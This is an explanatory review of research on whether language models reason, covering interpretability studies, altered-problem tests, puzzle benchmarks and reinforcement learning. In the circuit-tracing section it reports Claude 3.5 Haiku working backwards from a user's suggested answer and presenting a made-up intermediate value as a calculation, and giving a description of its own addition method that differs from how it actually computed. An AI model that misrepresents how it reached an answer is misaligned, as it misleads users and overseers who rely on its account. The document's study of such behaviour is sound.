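| Source of the prediction | R², places (latitude / longitude) | Median error, places | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Vectors for Wikipedia entries | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

The entry vectors had an advantage because Barenholtz had already identified the place or person each one belonged to, whereas Llama 2 had to infer it from the name. Llama 2 still located places far more precisely. But a high R² doesn't require locating places accurately within their countries. Assigning every place the average coordinates of its country gives about 0.96, which is higher than Llama 2's score, and most of Llama 2's advantage over the word vectors came from putting places in the right country.

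Barenholtz's results undermine the inference that a model with a readable map knows more than word statistics, but they don't show that Llama 2 has no map. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) argues that maps and timelines form in both word vectors and language models because how often two place names or dates occur together depends mainly on how far apart the places or dates are. If so, the map is in the statistics because real distances shaped the text, much as Piantadosi and Hill would expect. A model could learn its map from word statistics and still use it to answer questions.

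There is only a little evidence on whether models use these internal maps. Gurnee and Tegmark fixed a single neuron in the smallest Llama 2 at different values while the model completed sentences about when a song, film or book was written, and this changed the decade it predicted. Switching off another neuron worsened the model's predictions most in passages about climate, many of them tropical. So the model uses some information about period and region. But Gurnee and Tegmark did not move a city on the internal map and check whether the model's answers about it changed, which would be the equivalent of editing the Othello board.

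### Tracing an answer through Claude 3.5 Haiku

A probe can find only what researchers think to look for. *Circuit Tracing*, published by Anthropic in 2025, describes a method that requires less guesswork. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a "replacement model" that imitates parts of the original network using different units, called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how much each active feature contributes to the others and to the answer, and draw the main connections as a graph. The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. The researchers test it by suppressing or activating features in the original model.

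Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. In one test, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered "Austin", which it could have done by remembering a similar sentence. In the graph, however, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. Interventions in the original model agreed with the graph:

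| Change to the activations | What the model answered |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress "Dallas" | Capitals of other states |
| Suppress "say a capital" | Words that are not capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Sacramento |

A memorised sentence doesn't easily explain the last result, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas. But the graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. The model therefore reached its answer partly by recall, through this shortcut, and partly by a two-step inference.

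A model that produces one token at a time can still prepare for later ones. Lindsey and colleagues had Haiku complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. The model ended the line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed that feature, it wrote a line that led up to "habit" instead. When they activated "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, so the model may not always plan, or the method may miss some plans.

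To add 36 and 59, the model used two routes in parallel. One produced a rough estimate near 92. The other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. If the estimate is off by less than 5, only 95 fits both results.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, but learned to do addition through whatever internal changes training produced. A model's account of how it got an answer is therefore weak evidence of how the model computed it.

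Steps that a model writes before its answer can mislead in the same way. In one problem, the user suggested a final answer, and Haiku needed the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't work out. Haiku worked backwards from the suggested answer to find an intermediate value that would produce it, then presented that value as the result of a calculation. In another problem, which required the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched its internal ones.

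The model also used its addition features in text that contained no written sum. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal has published one volume a year since 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction became 1998.

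Some operations also carried over between languages. The researchers asked the model in French and in Chinese for the opposite of "small". When they replaced its "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt, it gave a synonym instead. Because they had to activate the "synonym" features at about six times their usual strength, the experiment suggests that later layers can use such features in any language, but it is weaker evidence that they normally do.

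### What circuit tracing leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they believe that even these capture only a small part of what the model was doing. The results show that Haiku sometimes infers an answer in two steps and sometimes plans a rhyme, but not how often it does either. The published examples probably also overrepresent simple mechanisms, since complicated ones are less likely to produce a readable graph.

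The replacement model also doesn't reproduce all of the original's activity. It copies the original's attention patterns, so the graph can't show why a head attends to one word and not another. This gap is serious because learning where to attend was the main obstacle in the small Pythia models.

### Arithmetic by many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a less favorable conclusion about arithmetic in four other models (two sizes of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J). They used short prompts such as "226 − 68 =", which the models had to answer immediately. They identified the parts of each network that the answer depended on by copying in activations from other problems. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, about 200 neurons in each middle and later layer, roughly 1.5% of the layer's neurons, were enough to account for most of the model's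 performance.

The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to simple rules. One neuron was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others depended on whether a number was even, or on the range it fell in. No single rule gives the answer, but their effects on the scores add up. As a simplified example, suppose one rule raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another raises those of numbers ending in 8, and a third raises those of numbers from 140 to 165. Only 158, the correct answer, fits all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this combination of rules a "bag of heuristics".

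The researchers tested this by switching off all the neurons for one kind of rule at a time. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. They then switched off the neurons that best matched the rules relevant to each individual problem. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons for irrelevant rules.

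Nikankin and colleagues examined checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and found that the rules accumulated gradually, with no sign of an earlier method that they replaced. The analysis began with the first checkpoint that was already good at arithmetic, so it can't show whether the ability first appeared suddenly.

The findings for Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku are similar in that both models combined rough ranges with more exact information about the numbers. The findings differ partly in whether they describe individual neurons or what the neurons achieve together. The test problems also partly ruled out the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying, because Llama 3 reads any number up to 1,000 as a single token. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

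### Whether a collection of rules is reasoning

In the behavioural sense of reasoning, only the answers matter, so a bag of heuristics is as good as an algorithm if it gets them right. Llama 3 sometimes gave wrong answers, even with numbers below 1,000. Its heuristics gave slightly less support to the correct answer on the problems it got wrong, but the failures didn't come from a shortage of relevant heuristics.

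Taken literally, the mechanism sense excludes any collection of shortcuts, including a bag of heuristics. But these heuristics combine to handle sums that have no neuron of their own, so they aren't a list of remembered cases. There are about 500,000 ways to add two whole numbers without exceeding 1,000, and Nikankin and colleagues studied only about 3,200 neurons for addition. Generality is a matter of degree, and this procedure is general only within a limited range, since nothing in the heuristics would extend to fifty-digit numbers.

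A procedure can also be more general than its parts. People memorise the sums of single digits, then add numbers of any length by applying those sums one column at a time. A language model that writes out long addition could use its internal rules in the same way. So evidence that a model uses heuristics within a single pass doesn't show that it lacks a general method when it can write down its steps.

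Neither finding settles whether the model understands what numbers mean. The feature for sums near 92 represents something about size, while a rule for carrying digits can work without doing so. Piantadosi and Hill could count this as part of the meaning of a number, but in Bender and Koller's view it would still not connect numbers to anything outside language.

### Unspoken steps in newer models

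The researchers behind the Spanish experiment also tested multi-step inference in larger and more recent models. They read activations with a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculate how a tiny change in the activations would alter the model's final layer, at the current position and later ones, and average the result over 1,000 texts. The averaging removes effects specific to one context and leaves a general tendency to say certain words. Each word w in the vocabulary then has a direction v_w, and its score for an activation h is roughly:

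score of w = v_w · h

The highest-scoring words are those that the activation makes the model more likely to output at some point, even if the model never outputs them. When the model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" scores highly in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

To replace "spider" with "ant", the researchers measured how much of the activation lay along each word's direction and exchanged the two amounts. For example, amounts of 3.0 for "spider" and 0.2 for "ant" would become 0.2 and 3.0, with the rest of the activation unchanged. After this exchange, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

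The researchers repeated this swap on 50 questions with a known middle step, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the middle step worked about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, so the model was using the animal before it had computed the number of legs. If the direction for "spider" already contained some of the answer "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

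Some problems involved more than one hidden step. When Opus 4.5 answered (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down, 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the word list at successively later layers. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* explains that such values are expected because the natural way to compute a sum like this needs an intermediate result that is in neither the question nor the answer. Each step could still rely on a bag of heuristics, but the steps happen in sequence, and later steps use earlier results.

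The paper also gives a reason to distrust probes. The researchers built a probe for each middle step and split each probe into a part made up of word directions and a remainder. The word-direction part accounted for only 10 to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed it as predicted in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers kept the relevant word directions fixed. Most of what the probe detected therefore had little to do with how the model reached its answer.

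In a broader test on Sonnet 4.5, researchers removed the ten strongest word directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to say. At the strongest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Predictions of ordinary text changed much less, and MMLU scores barely changed. GSM8K scores fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once, presumably because it could keep intermediate results in the text.

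These experiments offer a way to test one version of the distinction between predicting text and reasoning. Without these representations, Sonnet 4.5 can still do much of its text prediction but loses the ability to make multi-step inferences that it doesn't write out. Both processes occur inside one model, which uses them together to choose its next token, so the distinction doesn't separate systems that predict from systems that reason.

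The evidence is limited because at least 30% of the swaps failed, most of the questions had a single hidden step, and the basic lens covers only concepts that one token can name. The paper's comparison of these representations to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists associate with consciousness also drew criticism. axrlab's *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* reports an objection from Erik Hoel that models with publicly available parameters don't show the three distinct groups of layers that the paper describes. That objection concerns how the network is organised, not the results of the swaps. In the invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, Neel Nanda independently replicated some of the findings on a public model. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude itself because Anthropic doesn't release its parameters.

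### A simpler description of the network

The same experiments are relevant to emergence in the complex-systems sense because they test for compressed representations and reusable building blocks, two of the signs that Krakauer and colleagues look for. In Sonnet 4.5, about 25 word directions were typically active at once, and they accounted for less than 10% of the variation in the activations. The same replacement of "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent.

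Across 16 kinds of questions about countries, months, animals and number words, such replacements worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the replacement. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Describing the model in terms of a few active concepts therefore predicts some of its behaviour, but far less reliably than mass and pressure predict the flow of water. Similarly, Lindsey and colleagues' most consistent finding about Claude 3.5 Haiku was that even simple answers depended on an enormous number of interacting parts.

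## Altered problems: whether reasoning survives a change of surface

Researchers change details of a question that shouldn't matter to a system that reasons, such as the names or numbers in a word problem, and measure how far accuracy falls. A pupil who can work out the cost of 7 pencils at 12 cents each can also work out the cost of 8 erasers at 13 cents each, but a model that has only memorised the first answer can't. Anyone who can use a chatbot can try this kind of test, whereas tracing how a model computes an answer requires access to its activations.

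A drop in accuracy doesn't always mean that a model was reciting. The altered problem must be as hard as the original, and 67 × 89 is harder than 7 × 12. Researchers also need to know how people do on both versions, since most people make more mistakes when something familiar changes. They also need enough questions to rule out chance. If a model gets 90 of 100 original problems right and 85 of 100 altered ones, the standard error of the difference is about 4.7 percentage points, so chance could easily have produced the gap.

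### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu and colleagues (2023) created "counterfactual tasks" by taking tasks that language models did well and changing an assumption behind each one. One is addition in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and 27 + 35 is 63 instead of 62. The procedure is the same as in base 10, except that a carry happens at nine rather than ten.

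GPT-4 and the other models did much worse on the altered tasks, whether or not the prompt asked them to reason step by step. Wu and colleagues also asked simpler questions to check that the models had understood the new rule. GPT-4 usually answered these correctly, so it often understood the rule but couldn't apply it reliably.

The models still beat chance in most cases. A model that only reproduced base-10 sums would fail every base-9 sum that involves a carry. The results therefore suggest that the models had part of a general ability and relied on familiar cases for the rest. The comprehension questions rule out misunderstanding, but the errors could still come from lack of practice. Someone who has added in base 10 since childhood will also make more mistakes in base 9, even though they can reason about numbers.

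### When the right answer is an unlikely sentence

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue that a system trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is probable text, even on tasks where its probability is irrelevant.

One of their tasks is the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 3, "the cat sleeps" becomes "wkh fdw vohhsv". Decoding takes the same steps whether the message is a likely sentence or an unlikely string of words, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of the high-probability messages and only 13% of the low-probability ones.

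The size of the shift mattered too. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) explains that a shift of 13 is common in training data because people on internet forums use it to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions. A shift of 2 is much rarer. GPT-4 was better at decoding the shift of 13, even after McCoy and colleagues accounted for the length and probability of the text. Difficulty can't explain this gap, because a shift of 2 takes fewer steps when counting through the alphabet and is if anything easier. GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference when it had to encode messages, but it got 2% right with one shift and none with the other, and this kind of test can't show anything unless the model can do the task at least some of the time.

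A follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), repeated the test on OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. It also wrote more tokens when the answer was improbable, both on ciphers and on three other tasks, including reversing a list of words. Reinforcement learning had raised accuracy, but accuracy still depended on how probable the answer was.

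The effect shows that o1 didn't rely on the decoding procedure alone, because a procedure carried out without mistakes would work equally well on any message. But o1 must still have done some decoding, because guessing alone couldn't recover 47% of a set of improbable sentences. The most likely explanation is that o1 decoded imperfectly and filled the gaps with probable words, as a person would when reading bad handwriting.

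### New numbers and irrelevant details

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K word problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did.

Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected in 2025 that much of this could be chance. A model whose true accuracy is 85% will score between about 78% and 92% on most sets of 100 questions, so its scores on 50 such sets will vary widely even if it is equally accurate on every version. Its score on the 100 original problems is just as uncertain, so a drop of a few points is weak evidence for any one model. The drop across most models is stronger evidence of a real decline, but they were all tested on the same 100 originals, so their results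 aren't independent. The altered problems also tended to use larger numbers, which makes the arithmetic harder.

The results of a second experiment are harder to explain by chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues added a sentence to each problem that sounded relevant but wasn't. One problem asks how many kiwis someone picked over three days and mentions that five of them were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. Accuracy fell for every model, by up to 65%. The experiment had no human baseline. School problems rarely include unneeded numbers, so pupils also learn to use every number they see, and some would probably subtract the five too.

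### Apple's four puzzles

Several of the same researchers, who worked at Apple, then looked for problems whose difficulty they could raise step by step without changing the rules. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, chose four puzzles:

| Puzzle | Task | Moves in the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
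| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with another agent unless their own is there | 11 for n = 3 with a two-seat boat |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks, moving only the top block of a stack | Grows roughly in line with the number of blocks |

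Adding disks changes more than the puzzle's surface, because the solution takes more work. But the same method works for five disks and for ten, so someone who knows it should at least make a good start on the larger puzzle.

The study mainly compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a program checked every move. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and every model scored zero on large ones.

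As the puzzles got larger, the reasoning models at first wrote longer chains of thought, but near the size where accuracy collapsed they began to write shorter ones, although they had plenty of tokens left. The shortening was clearest in OpenAI's o3-mini. When the prompt included an algorithm for solving the puzzle, the models still failed at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that reasoning models don't develop problem-solving abilities that generalise beyond a certain complexity.

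The second result is weaker for Checker Jumping than for Tower of Hanoi. The algorithm for Tower of Hanoi specifies every move, so the model only has to carry it out. The algorithm for Checker Jumping tries each possible move and backtracks after a dead end, so the model still has to search.

### Output limits and impossible crossings

In the comment *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025), who credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, argued that the experiment's design caused the collapse. One objection was that the models ran out of tokens. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for the 12-disk solution but not the 13-disk one. This explains failures on the largest puzzles in the original paper, and Apple later dropped the results for more than 12 disks. It can't explain the collapse itself, which came before nine disks for most models, as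 Lawsen concedes. The eight-disk solution has 255 moves and takes only about 2,550 tokens.

Lawsen suggests that models stop early to keep their answers short, and quotes one output that reads "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". But stopping early doesn't explain the illegal moves that Apple's program found well before the end. With eight disks, the first typically came around move 40 or 50.

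Another objection was that Apple had counted unsolvable cases of River Crossing as failures. This was correct, because the puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a three-seat boat. The revised paper covers only smaller numbers of pairs.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a replication by a Spanish team, tested solvable crossings instead. According to The Decoder, the models reliably solved even large ones but still struggled with some of moderate size. A large crossing can be easy if the boat has enough seats. With four seats, two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and the same two trips can repeat until everyone is over. This never separates an actor from their agent, and it works the same way for 100 pairs as for 10. A small crossing with barely enough seats has no such pattern and requires a search through possible moves.

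Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and nearly all the answers were correct, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics. The models therefore had the algorithm in some form, but they may have recalled it, since it appears in many programming textbooks. Shojaee and colleagues reply that letting a model use a program is like letting a student use software in an exam on integration, where the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student can do the work.

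Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, concedes in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, that many people also fail the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with eight disks. He replies that people invented computers to do such tedious tasks without mistakes. That is a fair complaint about a product, but in making it he gives up the claim that these failures distinguish models from beings that reason.

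The River Crossing puzzle with three pairs gives Apple's defenders a better argument. It can be solved in 11 trips, so neither the output limit nor the length of the task explains a failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed it, usually making a mistake by the fourth trip, yet it almost always completed the 31 moves of the five-disk Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few worked examples of River Crossing beyond the smallest sizes. If so, the models depended on having seen similar solutions, which is what tests with altered problems are meant to detect.

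### Whether small errors explain the collapse

Apple counted a solution as correct only if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal. As with exact match on long answers, the chance of failure therefore grows with the number of moves. A model that used the same method for any number of disks and got each move right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, would complete the 127 moves for seven disks 88% of the time. Its success rate would fall to about 36% on the 1,023 moves for ten disks and 2% on the 4,095 moves for twelve.

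In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles and report that accuracy dropped sharply beyond a certain puzzle size, often by more than 50%. They take an abrupt drop as a sign of pattern matching because they assume that accuracy would decline gradually with real algorithmic reasoning. But they overlook that the chance of success also falls abruptly under their own formula, which raises the per-move accuracy to the number of moves.

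A constant error rate per move doesn't fit Apple's results, though. If "near-perfect" accuracy with five disks means 95%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made an error on about one move in 600, and at that rate it should have solved eight disks about two-thirds of the time. It solved almost none. It also got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. The error rate must have risen with the size of the puzzle, so all-or-nothing scoring explains only part of the collapse.

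Shojaee and colleagues also tried to rule out bad luck in drawing tokens by having DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable one. With eight disks, it then solved none of the puzzles, compared with 18% with random draws, so randomness wasn't the main cause of its failures. Compounding errors remain a possible cause, because the most probable token can also be wrong.

One way to find out whether a model can do the individual steps is to give it one step at a time. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this for 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model received only the current position and had to produce the next move. The program discarded badly formatted answers and kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and always makes the same mistake when it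 is wrong, the correct move wins with probability:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99, a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of completing all the moves without an error, and a lead of four about 99%. The system made every move correctly, using fairly small models without extended reasoning. The models could therefore do every step the long solution required, but they couldn't keep it up unaided. An ordinary program kept the record of the game and counted the votes.

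Voting works only if wrong answers are less common than the right one at every step. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that this holds for Tower of Hanoi but not for Checker Jumping. They gave the models the full strategy and asked for one move at a time. OpenAI's o4-mini made few errors on most positions, but with 12 or more checkers of each colour, it was wrong more than half the time on a few positions. GPT-5.2 had the same problem with 15 checkers of each colour. More votes don't help on those positions, because the model keeps choosing the same wrong move.

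The hard positions differed from model to model, so they weren't simply the hardest parts of the puzzle. A system that applied one general rule should not be reliable on nearly every position but usually wrong on a few similar ones. However, Pushkin and Abbé reduced these errors by having the models work out eight moves ahead instead of one, which sometimes exposed a mistake. This way, o4-mini solved puzzles with up to 13 checkers of each colour (195 moves), compared with 11 (143 moves) when it worked out only one move ahead.

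### Newer models on the same puzzles

In late 2025, language models could still solve Tower of Hanoi only up to a limited size. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) used only this puzzle, because it has a solution at every size, and found a limit of roughly seven to eight disks for Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1.

The results on Blocks World look different. In Apple's experiments, DeepSeek-R1 solved 44% of the puzzles with four blocks and none with thirty. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro produced valid and often optimal plans of hundreds of moves. The model's chains of thought grew in proportion to the length of the plan, without the shortening that Apple had seen. In them, the model listed which blocks lay on top of the ones it needed and dealt with them in order.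 The experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku showed that a written chain of thought can misrepresent how a model got its answer, but here the text contains the work that the task requires, and the plans were correct.

The 2025 collapse on Blocks World was therefore a limit of those models rather than of language models in general. There is less evidence about River Crossing. Utsho and colleagues tested models including GPT-5 Pro and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro on it, and report collapses across their puzzles. But those two models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026.

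Picture puzzles are a harder test for those newer models. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) had models find their way through 50 mazes one action at a time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 11 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 7, while no earlier model had solved more than 4. Both could follow long routes, some with more than 80 actions, but neither solved any of the 35 mazes in which a switch controlled a gate. The paper attributes the failures to both models applying a familiar convention to an unfamiliar object. This resembles the 2023 base-9 result, although mistakes in reading the picture could also have contributed.

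### Simple questions, asked again and again

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combined altered problems with repetition. The test has 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change names, order or layout but keep the logic. The questions are simple, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. In the final set, at least three of four people had answered each original correctly.

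Each of 18 models answered every question six times. If c of the six answers are right, the chance that four answers drawn from them are all right is:

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose 4 answers from c. One wrong answer in six cuts this from 100% to 33%. The score for a family multiplies the results for its four questions, so it estimates the chance of 16 right answers in a row. The five best models did as follows:

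| Model | One try | Four tries at one question, all right | Four tries at all four variants, all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |

The last column averages about 86%. If every answer by these models had the same independent chance of being wrong, the average would be about 60%. The actual scores are higher because the mistakes cluster on certain questions. GPT-6.2 Astra got nearly every question either right on every try or wrong on every try.

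Kelly and colleagues conclude that the leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks, because the models got at least one answer right in almost every family. This measure is generous because it counts success on any of a family's four variants. When questions are counted individually, GPT-6.2 Astra got about 2% wrong however often it tried.

The variants also weren't always equally hard. On average, they were about as difficult for models as the originals, but in many families one question caused most of the errors. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which led to 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three questions combined. When models from three companies fail the same version, it probably contains a difficulty that its writers didn't notice. Some of the gap between the columns therefore reflects harder questions rather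 than sensitivity to wording.

The human comparison favours the models more than the title suggests. People working without tools got 90.8% of the originals right on a single try, and each of the five best models scored higher than that across the whole test. The people did not have to answer the variants or repeat any questions. If they made independent mistakes at that rate, they would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time, though their mistakes would presumably cluster too. The sample was also biased, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The scores therefore show how models do on their known weak points, and would be higher on everyday questions.

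Most of those weak points are visual. Errors in perception, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects, made up 73% of the wrong answers. A model that miscounts the objects in a picture may still reason correctly from the wrong number. Longer reasoning did little to reduce these errors. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its consistency score from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision. People, by contrast, did best on the visual questions.

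Models still make the mistake that the earlier tests were designed to detect. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed the changed detail, or accepted a false premise. These errors made up less than 1% of all answers, even with the weaker models included. The figure is approximate, because another language model sorted the errors and most of the questions weren't altered versions of famous puzzles.

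## Reinforcement learning: new reasoning or better use of old

Reinforcement learning trains a reasoning model on its own attempts instead of existing text, so the model could in principle find ways of reasoning that nobody has written down. Researchers disagree about whether this happens or whether the training only makes the model more reliable at what it learned in pre-training.

### Training on checkable answers

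The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek announced in January 2025. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe training it from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without showing it worked solutions, because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They instructed the model only to reason before answering, and a program checked the final answer and the format.

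The training signal for each attempt, called its advantage, depends on how its reward (say 1 for right and 0 for wrong) compares with the rewards of a group of attempts at the same problem. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the formula:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is right, its advantage is about 3.9, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

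R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during reinforcement learning. This stage of training included no solutions for the model to copy. But the method can only reinforce solutions that the model already writes at least sometimes.

### The "aha moment"

While solving an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version of R1-Zero interrupted its solution with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then went back over the problem step by step. Guo and colleagues say a sudden increase in the use of the word "wait" marked this "aha moment", and they present the moment as evidence that the model had developed new strategies by itself.

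In DeepSeek's word counts, reflective language increased mostly gradually. Ten reflective words, including "mistake" and "check", became five to seven times as frequent over training. The change in "wait" was more abrupt: it was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. In a similar experiment, *Logic-RL* (2025) found some self-reflection by step 10 and no sudden jump in any of the words it counted.

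The phrases weren't new either. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained. It already wrote "Aha" and "wait", and one answer included "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that this came from the pre-training data, which included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models and a lot of text that spells out reasoning. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek clarified what data it had used and toned down its humanlike descriptions of the model after comments from peer reviewers.

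In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word "wait" through the training of many open models. In 18 reinforcement learning runs on base models that almost never used the word, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but the word stayed nearly absent in 17 of them. One model's accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, and it wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. In the open model OLMo-3, the word became common during a late stage of pre-training whose data included written-out reasoning. Reinforcement learning then more than doubled its frequency.

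So reinforcement learning rarely creates this habit, and models can improve greatly without the habit. But reinforcement learning can change how a model uses it. Kou and colleagues inserted an arithmetic error into partial solutions and checked whether the model wrote "wait" or a similar word within two sentences. After reinforcement learning, OLMo-3 was better at distinguishing incorrect solutions from correct ones, although it also wrote such words more readily in general.

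Liu and colleagues sampled 100 responses from R1-Zero to each of a set of questions. On nearly half of the questions, responses that included self-reflection were no more accurate than those without it. This comparison may understate the benefit of self-reflection, since a model may be more likely to reflect when an attempt is already going badly.

Responses also grew much longer during training, which DeepSeek took as a sign that the model was learning to think for longer. Liu and colleagues point out that the training method, as originally published, divides each attempt's training signal by its length. A 1,000-token wrong answer therefore gets a tenth of the per-token penalty of a 100-token one, which encourages long wrong answers. This division can't fully explain the growth, because it also favours short correct answers, and R1-Zero's correct answers were about eight times as long as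 the base model's.

### One attempt or many

A more direct test is to compare which problems a model can solve before and after training. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 99% chance of getting at least one right answer in 256 attempts. The formula, 1 − (1 − 0.02)^256, is exact because the attempts are independent random draws, unlike the similar formula for tokens in an answer.

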